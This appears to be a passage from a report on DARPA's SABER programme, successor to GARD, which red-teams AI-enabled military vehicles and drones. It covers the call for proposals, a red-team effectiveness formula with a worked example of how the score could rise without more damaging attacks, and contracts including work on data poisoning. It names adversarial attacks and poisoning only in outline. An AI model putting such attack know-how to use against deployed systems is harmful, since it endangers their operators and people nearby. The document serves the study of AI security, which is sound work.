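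The partnership had barely begun by August 2026. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* counted 129 participating institutions but no active projects and no published outcomes.

#### SABER

Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) is the closest successor to GARD. It aims to build a red team, a group that acts as an opponent, to test military ground vehicles and drones that rely on AI. DARPA writes on its programme page, *SABER*, that the security risks of such systems in operation "remain largely unknown".

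A year or more after GARD, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation to bidders, stated that no adequate tools existed for testing attacks on military systems outside the laboratory. The slide with this statement cites the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Bastian manages SABER and had a reason to stress the gap. The statement is only partly a criticism of GARD, because GARD's rules excluded attacks on military systems and most research had taken place under laboratory conditions. The slide also lists missing test sites, procedures and guidelines for certifying red teams, which a software library could not have supplied.

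Like GARD, SABER has a toolkit as one of its main products, but outsiders may see less of it than they did of GARD's. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says researchers must get the agency's approval before they publish. It also says that SABER is for finding weaknesses and is "not interested in defense".

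DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the call for proposals, sets out a 24-month programme with two nine-month exercises. DARPA fixed the measure of success in advance:

Red team effectiveness = 1 / (wP × P + wT × T + wC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the three weights add up to 1. The score should exceed the first experiment's result by 10 per cent in the third month, 20 per cent in the sixth and 40 per cent in the ninth.

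Suppose the weights are 0.5 for performance (P) and 0.25 each for time (T) and cost (C). If P is 0.8 and both T and C are 0.6, the score is 1 / (0.4 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 1.43. Reducing all three values to 0.5 would raise the score to 2.0, which meets the 40 per cent target. But the team could also reach 2.0 by cutting T and C to 0.2 and leaving P at 0.8. The attacks would then be quicker and cheaper but do no more damage. DARPA would need to publish the separate values for outsiders to know what had improved.

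SABER was at an early stage in 2026. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in February (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May, so a company that helped build XAI's toolkit is now working on GARD's successor.

The exercises could give unusually direct evidence about what GARD left behind. In the first month of each exercise, the red team uses only existing techniques and tools. If those include the Toolbox and they work well on a real vehicle, the exercise will show that GARD's work is useful outside the laboratory. If the new tools then do much better, it will also show how much GARD left undone.
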